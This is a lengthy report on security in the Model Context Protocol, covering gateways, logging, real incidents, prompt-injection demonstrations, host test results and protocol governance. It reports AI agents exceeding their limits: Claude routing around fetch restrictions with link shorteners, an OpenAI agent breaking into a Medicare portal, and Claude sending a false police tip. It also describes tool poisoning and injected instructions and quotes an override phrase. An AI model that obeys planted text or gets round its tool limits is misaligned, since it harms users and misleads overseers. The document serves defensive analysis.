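Gateways are good at enforcing rules that software can check exactly. They can block a tool that isn't on an approved list, stop an agent that sends 300 emails in a minute, or hold back a tool definition that has changed. If a server turns out to be malicious, the company can cut off everyone's access to it at the gateway.

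A network gateway cannot monitor calls to local servers, because the host exchanges messages with them directly, without the new headers. An employee may also bypass the gateway when connecting to a remote server, unless the company blocks that route. The NSA recommends regular network scans for unapproved servers, but a scan won't find a local server with no open network port.

A gateway also has trouble telling a genuine request from an attack. A scanner may catch the phrase "ignore your previous instructions", but a calendar note that reads "Finance wants Pat copied on all budget documents" could be either. Ana's conversation might help to tell them apart, but the gateway doesn't have it.

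Even an exact record can omit an important detail. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A log of the requested addresses would show the shortening service, so someone would have to follow the link to find the actual page.

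Tests with published methods suggest that scanners should be combined with other safeguards. The add-on defences that Yang and colleagues tested often failed against look-alike tools, and most of the command-injection alarms that Kraishan checked were false. The NSA calls security proxies designed for MCP "limited" and "still maturing", and advises caution when using them with sensitive data.

The company that runs an agent can also monitor it before a call leaves the host. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If it flags either, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

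### How long two incidents went unreported

Two incidents in 2026 show how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed, even at the companies that build the models.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, to say that the model had read parts of program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records.

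The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the website had never forwarded it to them.

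Anthropic's own report, published two days later, lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website as one of four types of unintended action. It doesn't name the organisations affected or give a date of discovery. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after Claude sent it. That allows a rough comparison of the delays:

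| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company found out | Within 54 days | After more than 62 days |
| Company told the agency | At least 29 days after finding out | Less than 19 days after finding out |
| Total delay | 83 days | 81 days |

Most of the Philadelphia delay came from late detection. In the Medicare case, at least a third of the delay came after OpenAI had found the breach. A legal deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident could have shortened that later part, but it would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner.

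None of these accounts mentions MCP or any other tool protocol. The OpenAI agent sent instructions through the portal's public reporting interface without an account, and Claude filled in a web form. Both agents must have had some tool for reaching the web, which may or may not have used MCP. The incidents are evidence of how slowly companies detect and report what agents do, but they don't show that MCP failed.

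The volume of records makes detection harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, from January.

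Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%). Claude reviewed those, found the same four incidents and identified no others as serious. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many unknown incidents the scan may have missed.

Long delays in discovering or disclosing incidents may be common. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, including two it rated critical, which it had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A month earlier, it had begun introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These disclosures cover only incidents that companies found and chose to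 publish, so they can't show how long the typical incident goes unnoticed.

### The costs of keeping records

Complete records create a privacy problem. If a company logs every input and result, its logs will contain the text of its employees' emails and perhaps their medical appointments. MCP also lets developers copy inputs into headers so that network equipment can route calls by region or customer, which makes the problem worse if the inputs are sensitive. The proposal for this feature warns that proxies and logging systems can read the headers, and advises against putting passwords or personal information in them.

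A host could store a hash of each result instead of the full text. An investigator could then confirm that a surviving copy of Ana's guest list was genuine, but could not recover the list from the hash. Hashes also do little to hide short values such as phone numbers, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

Deleting records quickly protects privacy but can destroy evidence. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia 83 days after the breach, so a portal that kept its logs for 60 days would have had nothing left to compare with OpenAI's version of events. A company could keep full records of payments and outgoing messages for several months, but for a weather lookup record only the time, account and tool name.

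Gateways concentrate these risks. Anyone who breaks into one may be able to read every call that passes through it, steal tokens for many servers and alter the records of the break-in. The NSA recommends cryptographically signing sensitive messages, which would let the recipient detect changes made in transit. A gateway that only forwards these messages and lacks the signing key could still read them but could not alter them unnoticed.

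A gateway failure can also disrupt everyone's work. If the gateway blocks calls whenever its checks fail, as Microsoft's does, employees lose access to all the tools behind it. If it lets calls through instead, they run unchecked. Running several copies of the gateway reduces the risk of an outage, and the July 2026 version makes this easier because any copy of a server can handle any request. Extra copies don't protect against a stolen administrator password that works on all of them.

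## Which harms would common practices prevent?

Published reports of security problems in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describe attacks that harmed people, flaws that researchers found in real software with no known victim, or demonstrations in which researchers built the attack themselves. Only the attacks with victims show what criminals actually do, although demonstrations prove that an attack can work.

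### Attacks with victims

In September 2025 an npm package called `postmark-mcp` began sending copies of its users' emails to a stranger. Postmark, an email-sending service, has its own MCP server on GitHub, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that another developer had copied it into an npm package of the same name. According to Koi Security, the company that discovered the theft, versions up to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that put a hidden recipient on every message.

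Koi's scanning software flagged the package. OSV's public database entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed it as malicious on 26 September, nine days after the release. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* reports that the developer deleted the package after Koi got in touch, but this did not protect people who had already installed it. Koi estimated from download counts that 3,000 to 15,000 emails may have leaked, but the true number is unknown.

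Most of the practices covered so far would not have detected this. The server added the recipient after the host had sent the call, so an approval dialog and the host's records would both have looked normal. A hash of the tool's definition would not have exposed the change, because the definition could stay the same. A signature would not have exposed it either, because the package's real developer made the change.

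Pinning the package version would have protected people who installed it before 17 September, but not those who installed it later. Pins also don't always cover dependencies, and *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports further examples from tests by the security company Corelight. A verified publisher name would have helped new users most by showing that the package did not come from Postmark, but only if they checked the name and cared about the difference.

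The best-documented case of late 2026 is a break-in at Mittwald, a German web-hosting company whose MCP server let customers manage their websites through AI assistants. According to the company's timeline (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mittwald*), an attacker first tested a flaw in the server on 21 October and began opening trial accounts two days later. On 27 October the attacker registered another account and, within minutes, exploited the flaw to read the tokens that keep customers signed in. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November and switched the server off, but by then the attacker had compromised 56 customer projects. After a second attack on the night of 11–12 November, the company shut down its customer portal again.

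Mittwald's managing director believes the attacker used AI, because some steps were only seconds apart. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) notes that the company offered no other evidence and that conventional scripts are also faster than a person.

It is also unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries. MCP's maintainers had published five flaws in their official TypeScript SDK on 20 October, the day before the attacker's first test. One of them could send one client's replies to another, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *MCP-SDK*. The timing suggests a possible link, but it doesn't show that the attacker used any of the five.

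Rules about tool names and approval steps would not have helped Mittwald, because the attacker broke into a web service and did not need to trick a model. Better monitoring might have helped, because the attacker spent four days trying simple attacks from trial accounts before the break-in, and no one noticed the break-in for another eight days. Short-lived tokens with narrow scopes could have reduced the damage.

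In a third case, the security company Apiiro reported in November 2026 on two fake MCP servers on GitHub that supposedly connected agents to cryptocurrency exchanges. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), they installed two programs on Windows computers, one that stole data and another that tampered with the clipboard, where users copy wallet addresses. Both programs started before the agent called any tool. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) points out that approval prompts for tool calls therefore could not stop them.

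The attackers' 23 wallets had received about $49,900 since February. The same operation had 36 code repositories online, so the sum doesn't show how much MCP users lost. Sandboxing the local server could have kept it away from the rest of the computer. A registry with verified names would have helped only users who consulted it, and these users were following the attackers' installation instructions.

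Attackers also look for MCP servers that are open to the internet. The security company Wiz set up decoys and recorded live attacks on them, including credential theft, prompt injection and attempts to mine cryptocurrency on them, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). These attacks had no victims because the targets were decoys, but requiring sign-in on real servers would keep many such attackers out.

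### Flaws without known victims

MCP Inspector, the official program for testing MCP servers, has a part that runs on the developer's machine and can start other programs there. Before version 0.14.1, it accepted commands without a sign-in from anyone who could reach it. Lumelsky (2025) explains in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* that a malicious website could reach that part through the developer's browser.

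Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596* rates the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. Anthropic received the first report on 26 March 2025 and an independent one from Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, on 18 April. The public entry followed on 13 June, 79 days after the first report. The timeline in Tenable's *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution* begins on 6 March.

The missing practice was authentication between two programs on the same machine. MCP's OAuth rules would not have required it, because they cover only remote servers. A tested requirement could ensure it with little effort. The tester would send an unauthenticated command and check that the program refuses it.

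Flaws in the official software kits can affect every product built with them. A flaw in the Python kit let a malicious server redirect a sign-in and steal the user's credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). Developers can get the fix by installing version 1.30.0 or 2.2.0.

The TypeScript flaws are harder to repair. Cornelißen warns that for three of the five, developers must change their own code or settings as well as update the kit. One of the three lets a server accept a token issued for a different service, so a server built with the official kit could break MCP's audience rule without its developer knowing. Even in the repaired version, the developer has to turn on the audience check.

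Some flaws will never be fixed because nobody maintains the server. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes coding agents that install abandoned servers because those servers appeared in their training data. A registry could mark such servers as abandoned and hosts could refuse to install them, but the agent would have to check the registry instead of relying on its training data.

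### The dispute over local servers

In April 2026, the security company OX Security claimed in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that MCP itself has a design flaw. To start a local server, a host reads a start-up command from its settings and passes it to the official MCP software development kit, which runs it. The researchers used this to run commands on six live platforms. They also got a malicious test entry into 9 of 11 MCP registries.

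The design is dangerous when an outsider can influence the start-up command. If Ana types the command into a chat application on a laptop, the kit runs the program Ana chose, but if a website lets visitors fill in the command, any visitor can run anything on the website's computer. Smimite, who audited a company's MCP server in response to the report, argues that the report's headline makes this narrower problem sound like a flaw in all of MCP.

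The headline numbers also need care. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* gives 73 million downloads for the Python kit and 57 million and 22 million for two popular packages that use it. These add up to 152 million, which is probably where "150M+" comes from. These counts include repeat and automated downloads, and most downloads don't show whether an outsider can reach the start-up command. The 200,000-server figure is an estimate, and the researchers had confirmed 7,374.

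Anthropic declined to change the design. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the company argued that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user must approve the change to the settings file. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers and to make developers responsible for securing them. The Model Context Protocol project similarly holds that a malicious local server can already run any code, because somebody chose to run it. The project still accepts reports of flaws that let a server escape from a sandbox.

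Anthropic's argument relies on user approval, so it is a good answer when a user knowingly starts a server but a poor one for Windsurf, a coding application. OX Security reports that planted text in Windsurf led to commands running without the user approving or doing anything.

The researchers wanted the official kits to run only commands from an approved list, or only those declared in advance in a manifest. They said this would instantly protect every product built on the kits. But an approved list may not be enough, since the researchers got around the one in a product called Upsonic by adding options to a permitted command. A sandbox is more dependable because it limits what the program can do after it starts.

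Still, leaving the problem to individual developers worked badly. When the researchers published, three of the ten products in their table of flaws had a patch, one had a warning, and the flaws in the other six had only been reported. The researchers had first contacted Anthropic on 7 January. A safer default in the kits would at least have given those developers a better starting point.

### Two demonstrations

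The WhatsApp demonstration relied on a malicious tool description. sammorrowdrums, who maintains a catalogue of MCP flaws, notes that the protocol doesn't require hosts to show descriptions to users, so the model can follow instructions that the user never sees.

Pinning would have stopped the server from swapping a harmless description for a malicious one. If the description had been malicious from the start, a scanner might have caught it, and so might a user who read it in full before approving the server.

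The GitHub demonstration worked because the agent had blanket access and anyone can post text in a public repository. If the agent's token had covered only that repository, it could not have leaked private code, whatever text it read. Planted text could still have made it do something unwanted there.

Neither attack depended on a single fault that someone could repair. A developer can limit a token's permissions or scan a tool's description, but the model still reads text written by strangers.

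### When every check passes

Suppose a calendar server has a verified name, an unchanged definition and a narrow token, and the host records every call. Ana asks the agent to read Thursday's invitations and reply to each one. One invitation contains an instruction to send the reply to an outside address with Ana's other appointments attached. Ana has allowed the agent to read invitations and send replies, so following the instruction breaks no rule about names or permissions. Whether the appointments leak depends on the model and on how carefully Ana reads the approval prompt.

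The seven-host test by Huang and colleagues used similar instructions, placed in tool definitions. They published the results in March 2026 but ran the tests in November 2025. The four attacks tried to make the agent read private files, secretly log the user's activity, show a deceptive link, and run a script from the internet. The researchers reported one outcome for each combination of host and attack:

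| Host | Model | Prevented | Partly successful | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | Several, chosen by default setting | 0 | 0 | 4 |

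Overall, the hosts prevented 16 of the 28 attacks, while 7 partly succeeded and 5 fully succeeded. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test by luck, because they run in a text terminal, which the researchers said could not produce such links. Cursor and Cline ran the internet script when the researchers explicitly told them to, so those two failures are weak evidence of how they handle planted text.

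Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model, and state that every host except Gemini CLI ran the same model. But their list of versions shows that only three hosts ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. Those three had identical totals, although a different attack partly succeeded on each. Cursor's failures could be due to the host, the model or both. Many attacks failed because the model refused, so a host that looked safe could become unsafe if its developer switched to a cheaper model.

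Older models resisted attacks poorly. The same paper cites MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark with 1,312 malicious test cases built on 45 real servers. OpenAI's o1-mini did worst, with attacks succeeding 72.8% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done much better in the seven-host test, but the two studies used different attacks and scoring, so their results can't be used to calculate the improvement. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

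Progress has also been uneven across models. In Yao and colleagues' test with injected deletion instructions, one low-cost model never followed the instructions, while four others followed them about half the time. Naming and permission rules would not prevent a host's developer from choosing one of those four.

A low success rate can still mean many victims. If 10,000 agents read a web page with a planted instruction and 99.5% of them ignore it, 50 follow it. The attacker can also try different wordings on a copy of the same model before publishing the page.

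Estimates differ on how often attackers plant instructions in tool definitions. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers, whereas Kraishan's much larger census found no overt cases. The difference is too large to be chance and probably arises because the scanners used different criteria for poisoning. Neither figure covers instructions planted in emails, invitations or web pages, which an attacker can write without publishing a server.

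### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Since no model resists every planted instruction, some designers try to ensure that obeying one does no harm. The simplest way is for the host to block every tool that sends data out once the agent has read text from a stranger. The block lasts until the user starts a new task. Ana's agent could then summarise the invitations but not answer them, so this approach rules out a lot of useful work.

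A more flexible design splits the work between two models. Suppose Ana asks for the budget agenda to go to everyone invited to Thursday's review:

1. A planning model sees only Ana's request and the list of tools. It writes a short program that finds the meeting, collects the guests' addresses and sends them the agenda.
2. Ordinary software runs the program one step at a time.
3. If a step requires reading free text, such as finding an address in a note, a second model does it. This model has no tools and can return only a value of the expected type, here an email address.
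4. The software keeps track of where each value came from. Before it sends the email, it checks a rule, for example that an address taken from a stranger's note needs Ana's approval.

A planted instruction can no longer add a step, because the model that writes the steps never reads it. At worst, the instruction changes a value, which the rule in the last step can catch.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced a system of this kind, CaMeL, and tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. That is a modest loss for an agent that can make payments, though a user who only wants summaries may not think the protection is worth it. Someone also has to write the rules for each tool, and a badly written rule would either let data out or bring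 back constant approval prompts.

The design has two gaps that matter for MCP. First, some requests can't be planned in advance. If Ana asks the agent to do whatever Pat's email says, the email has to influence the plan. Second, the planning model still reads tool definitions, so a poisoned definition would reach the model the design is supposed to protect. The host would have to review and pin definitions before the planning model reads them, so the split between models works best alongside the practices for naming.

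### Two categories out of ten

OWASP, a group that publishes lists of common software security risks, has a draft list of ten for MCP. Judging by their titles, only two are about text the agent reads: tool poisoning, and prompt injection through material such as documents. The other eight include exposed credentials, excessive permissions, tampered packages, missing authentication and missing records. This count does not show that ordinary security practices could deal with 80% of the risk.

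The count is also too low, because planted text plays a part in five of OWASP's ten categories. OWASP says attackers may retrieve exposed credentials through prompt injection. Its command injection entry includes commands that an agent builds from retrieved text, and another entry has "context injection" in its title.

More importantly, neither count, two or five, measures risk, because the list has no figures for how often each problem occurs or how much damage it does. Suppose a company has 50 incidents in a year, 30 of them in the two categories about text and 20 spread over the other eight. Those two categories then account for 60% of incidents. But if one of the remaining 20 exposes the entire customer database, it might do more damage than the other 49 combined.

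The count also depends on how the editors divide the list. If they merged the two categories about text and split authentication from authorization, which currently share an entry, the list would still have ten categories. Only one would then have a title about text the agent reads, but the change wouldn't make users any safer.

Counting victims would be better, but it has its own bias. In the three attacks with victims described above, nobody needed to plant text for a model to read. That may be because attackers prefer older, easier methods, or because investigators can find a malicious file or a strange account more easily than a planted sentence. When an agent follows a planted instruction in an invitation, the log records an authorized tool sending an email from the user's own account, just as it would for a legitimate email.

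## Who writes the rules, and who must follow them?

Anyone can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but a group of eight people decides whether to accept it. Developers can then ignore the new rule unless other software, a customer or a law makes them follow it.

### From proposal to release

Suppose a developer wants MCP to require hosts to ask for approval again whenever a tool's definition changes. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, the proposal would go through five steps:

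1. The developer persuades one of the project's working groups to sponsor the proposal. The maintainers shelve proposals that have no sponsor after 180 days.
2. The developer builds a working prototype. A written design is not enough.
3. The Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks, accept the proposal, reject it or send it back with comments.
4. The developer writes the specification text and finishes an example implementation. If the rule affects how programs visibly behave when they exchange messages, it also needs a test in the project's conformance suite.
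5. The sponsor marks the proposal "Final", and the change goes into the next version of MCP.

This rule would probably never get a test, because an approval step need not change any message and the guidelines exempt proposals with no observable protocol behaviour. Most rules about approval dialogs and stored records have the same problem, so they can become Final without anyone checking whether software follows them. Even when a proposal needs a test, its author can leave out a requirement by documenting a reason.

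A proposal can be marked Final in the Model Context Protocol index without being mandatory. The proposals on tool names and trace identifiers are both Final, but the naming rules are recommendations and the identifiers are optional.

The developer would also have to compete for the maintainers' time. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap of November 2026, proposals outside five priority areas face a longer wait and "a higher bar for justification". One of the five areas covers agent identity and security for companies. The work listed under the five areas does not include a common approval rule for destructive calls, although the roadmap leaves room for additions.

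Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules new versions of the specification for the last Tuesday of March and September, starting on 30 March 2027. Proposals must be Final two and a half months before a release. The best-supported official software development kits publish test versions a month after that deadline, and in the last month before the release the maintainers accept only critical fixes. The specification comes out on schedule even if a kit is late.

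This schedule gives developers time to find problems, as the ten-week trial of the July 2026 version did. But a proposal that misses the mid-January deadline for the March release has to wait until 28 September 2027, more than eight months later. Host makers can respond to a new attack much sooner, because they can add an approval step without a new version of MCP.

### Retiring an unsafe feature

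The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) used to remove some features abruptly. In March 2025 they added a way to send several messages in one batch, and in June they removed it. MCP's deprecation policy now requires at least twelve months between the version that marks a feature as deprecated and the version that removes it. The maintainers were reluctant to promise more because agent technology changes so quickly. At a meeting in New York, large companies that use MCP had called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt".

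In practice, the wait may be longer than a year. If the maintainers deprecate a feature on 30 March 2027, they can't remove it before 30 March 2028. The spring release is due on the last Tuesday of that month, the 28th, which is two days too early, so the feature would stay until September 2028 unless the maintainers moved the date. They could remove open registration, which they deprecated in July 2026, in the regular release of September 2027.

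If a feature has a published security flaw or known attacks and no other fix exists, the policy lets the maintainers cut the wait before removal to 90 days. But they can deprecate a feature only in a new version and remove it only in a later one. With two releases a year, those versions are six months apart, so the maintainers would have to publish an extra one to act faster.

The maintainers have not yet removed any feature under this policy, according to the Model Context Protocol list of deprecated features. Removing a feature won't erase it from existing software, because a kit can keep supporting older versions of MCP. The best-supported kits must mark deprecated features in their code and should display a warning when a program uses one. A developer who neither uses an official kit nor reads the list of changes may get no warning. The project has no shared data on how many programs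 use each feature, so it relies on the kits' maintainers to judge whether people still need a feature.

### Who pays and who decides?

On 9 December 2025, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation, and Anthropic gave MCP to it. The new foundation also started with Goose, an agent application from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents.

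Companies fund the foundation through membership fees, which the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page lists by level:

| Level | Fee | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight members at most) | $350,000–370,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000–220,000 | A vote for shared seats on the board |
| Silver | $5,000–95,000, depending on size | Can nominate people for committees |
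| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | No vote |

The eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each also has a representative on the committee that reviews new projects. Salivio (2026) reported in *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair* that Nalley, an Amazon executive, became chair of the board in February 2026. The foundation had 146 members then and 190 by May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026).

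The board controls the foundation's budget and strategy, but the MCP project makes its own technical decisions, so these fees don't buy a vote on MCP's rules. Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, seats belong to individuals, who keep them if they change employers. Two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, sit on the eight-person Core Maintainer group. They can veto any of the group's decisions and appoint or remove its members.

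Both Lead Maintainers, who have the final say, work at Anthropic, according to McDaniel's conference report, *AGNTCon + MCPCon 2026*. Anthropic no longer owns the project. Only Lead Maintainers can propose changes to this arrangement, and any change needs the agreement of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers (six of the eight) and the Linux Foundation's legal entity for such projects.

### Should companies regulate their own products?

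The argument for this arrangement is that it keeps one company from controlling the protocol. At the conference, the foundation's chief technology officer, Manik Surtani, argued that an open-source licence makes code available but leaves the founding company in control of the trademark and the plans. McDaniel reports his conclusion as "Neutral governance makes open permanent." A competitor has less reason to build on MCP if Anthropic could redirect it at any time.

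Companies that build hosts and servers also know which rules are practical, and the prototype requirement uses that knowledge. Public tests help smaller developers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) argues that without such tests, a standard can slowly become tied to the behaviour of its largest implementation.

These safeguards are designed to stop one company from taking over. According to a Model Context Protocol governance proposal, for example, the project gives seats to individuals partly to "prevent capture by any single organization". The weakness is that the safeguards don't address interests the companies share. A rule requiring hosts to keep records of harm to outsiders would cost every host's maker money, and the people it would protect have no seat. Universities and government bodies can join the foundation for free, but they don't get a vote.

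No evidence described here shows companies blocking a security rule to save money, and the July 2026 version of MCP tightened the rules on authorization even though this meant extra work for companies. But the foundation could easily show that it takes approval seriously. Yao and colleagues found that its own project, Goose, was one of the applications with no approval step by default, and Goose's maintainers could change that default without waiting for a new version of MCP.

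### Guidance from outside the project

The most detailed advice on MCP security comes from the industry group CoSAI and from the NSA. CoSAI is only partly independent, since the editors of its paper include employees of Anthropic and Google. CoSAI's board approved the paper on 8 January 2026, although the text is still labelled "Draft". For agents in general, the NSA refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre.

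| Source | Status | Naming | Permissions | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, July 2026 version | Specification with requirements and recommendations | Unique names within each server (recommended) | Check each token's audience if using MCP authorization (required); ask the user before calls (recommended) | Put the tool's name in a header for remote calls (required); keep logs (recommended) |
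| CoSAI, January 2026 | Recommendations, labelled "Draft" | Signed server code and lists of approved servers | Narrow, short-lived tokens; prompts that ordinary users can't turn off | Logs in the host, client and server, including the prompt behind each call |
| NSA, May 2026 | Recommendations | Check where a tool comes from before letting agents discover it automatically | Minimum access, sandboxes and separate tools for sensitive data | Logs of every call, connected to existing security systems |
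| OWASP's MCP list | Draft list of risks | Tool poisoning and tampered packages | Exposed credentials, excessive permissions and missing authentication | Missing records |

CoSAI and the NSA agree on most of the basics. Both want companies to check where a server's code comes from, limit what the server can access, treat its output as untrusted and keep detailed logs. CoSAI often writes that organisations "must" do these things, but it has no power to enforce this.

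The NSA and CoSAI differ on where to run servers that handle sensitive data. The NSA advises companies to always prefer a local server for private data, because that reduces the risk of a leak. CoSAI considers running everything on the user's machine suitable for development and personal use, but warns that it may not be secure enough for sensitive data in production. An ordinary laptop exposes the server to any malware the user installs. A company could satisfy both by running the server on its own isolated machine instead of an employee's laptop. The NSA probably has something like this in mind, since it also suggests making such servers available for internal use.

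CoSAI recommends either locking the host's confirmation prompt on or having the server ask for approval through elicitation. It also warns against relying on users alone. The NSA calls poor approval processes a security concern, but none of its nine recommendations is specifically about approval.

Some of this advice is already out of date. CoSAI recommends open registration for clients that can't register in advance, but MCP deprecated that method six months later. The NSA bases its criticism on the November 2025 version of MCP and warns that session IDs can be stolen, but the July 2026 version no longer uses them. A company that follows either paper today needs to check it against the current specification.

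Neither paper recommends how long to keep logs or when to tell outsiders that an agent has exposed their data. Those omissions matter for incidents like the Medicare breach.

### Standards that MCP borrows

Many of MCP's authorization rules come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body. Some of these rules are still drafts, including the one for client metadata documents, which MCP recommends instead of open registration. According to MCP's list of changes for its next version, software that supports these documents must follow version 03 of the draft instead of version 00. A change to an IETF draft can therefore lead to a change in what MCP requires.

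MCP also takes time to adopt standards that the IETF has finished. One example is DPoP, which ties a token to a secret key held by the client, so that a thief needs both. CoSAI recommended DPoP in January 2026, but the MCP roadmap in November still listed finishing the protocol's version of it as future work. The maintainers also plan to coordinate with two IETF groups on how an agent should identify itself when its user is away.

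The OpenID Foundation has so far influenced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) mainly through OpenID Connect, the foundation's existing standard for signing in. The MCP release candidate announcement describes changes that bring the protocol closer to how companies already use OpenID Connect.

The US standards institute NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for AI systems in general. CoSAI praises this and similar frameworks but argues that they assume a system's parts behave predictably, and that language models do not.

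### What makes developers comply?

Conformance tests give maintainers of the official software kits some reason to follow the protocol. Under Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, a kit must pass every applicable test to reach Tier 1 and 80% of them to reach Tier 2. Maintainers of a Tier 1 kit must also fix critical bugs, including serious security flaws, within seven days. If any test fails continuously for four weeks, the project can move the kit down a tier.

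A kit in Tier 3 has no minimum score. For example, in an August 2026 audit, the server part of the official PHP kit passed all 67 tests, but the client part passed only 10 of 50. The client failed 38 of the 39 tests on authorization, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. The tests revealed these failures, which the maintainers had openly listed. But developers can still build products with a low-tier kit, and the tier system doesn't rate finished hosts or servers.

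Software can enforce some rules. If a server rejects a call because of a mismatched header or a token meant for another service, the client's developer notices immediately, but a missing approval prompt doesn't cause calls to fail.

A host could refuse to connect to servers that lack a verified name or tool labels. This could be very effective, because server developers want to reach the host's users. But the host's maker would then offer fewer tools than its competitors. An agreement among the makers of several large hosts would reduce that disadvantage, and the foundation already brings many of these makers together.

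Admission rules for the official registry are a weaker way to enforce security practices. The registry could require labels or signed packages in addition to proof of who controls a name, but many hosts let users add servers without going through the registry. A company can set stricter rules for its own employees. CoSAI recommends a list of approved servers and software that blocks unsigned programs from running.

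Government purchasing could turn recommendations into obligations. The NSA wrote its paper partly for national security systems and defence contractors. The paper's logging advice is not binding, but if a defence agency put it into a contract, a supplier would have to follow it or lose the sale. Government bodies that join the foundation without a vote may have more influence as customers than as members.

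Insurers could also require sign-in and logs before covering losses caused by agents. To set a fair discount for these practices, they would need to know how much each one reduces losses. They can't learn that from the published cases, because these rarely include an estimate of the damage.

A law can apply to a company that uses MCP without mentioning the protocol. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect personal data with appropriate security measures, whatever software they use, so it applies to many companies whose MCP servers handle customers' data. According to CoSAI, a flaw in the MCP server of Asana, a project management software company, let data cross between customers in May 2025 and affected up to 1,000 organisations. If such data includes personal information covered by the regulation, a regulator can ask whether the company's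 safeguards were adequate.

This gives practices such as sign-in and narrow access some indirect legal force. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the risk, so a company can comply with the regulation without following every MCP recommendation, and following MCP doesn't prove compliance. Data protection law also doesn't cover every loss. If an agent wrongly orders $10,000 of machine parts without exposing anyone's personal data, the buyer has to rely on its contracts or on general liability law. The advice from CoSAI and the NSA might then help a court decide what a careful company would have done, even though neither document is binding.

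## How quickly does deployed software adopt new rules?

Outsiders usually can't tell whether deployed hosts and servers follow a new rule in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The July 2026 version is an exception, because it changed the first message a client sends to a server.

### A change that outsiders can see

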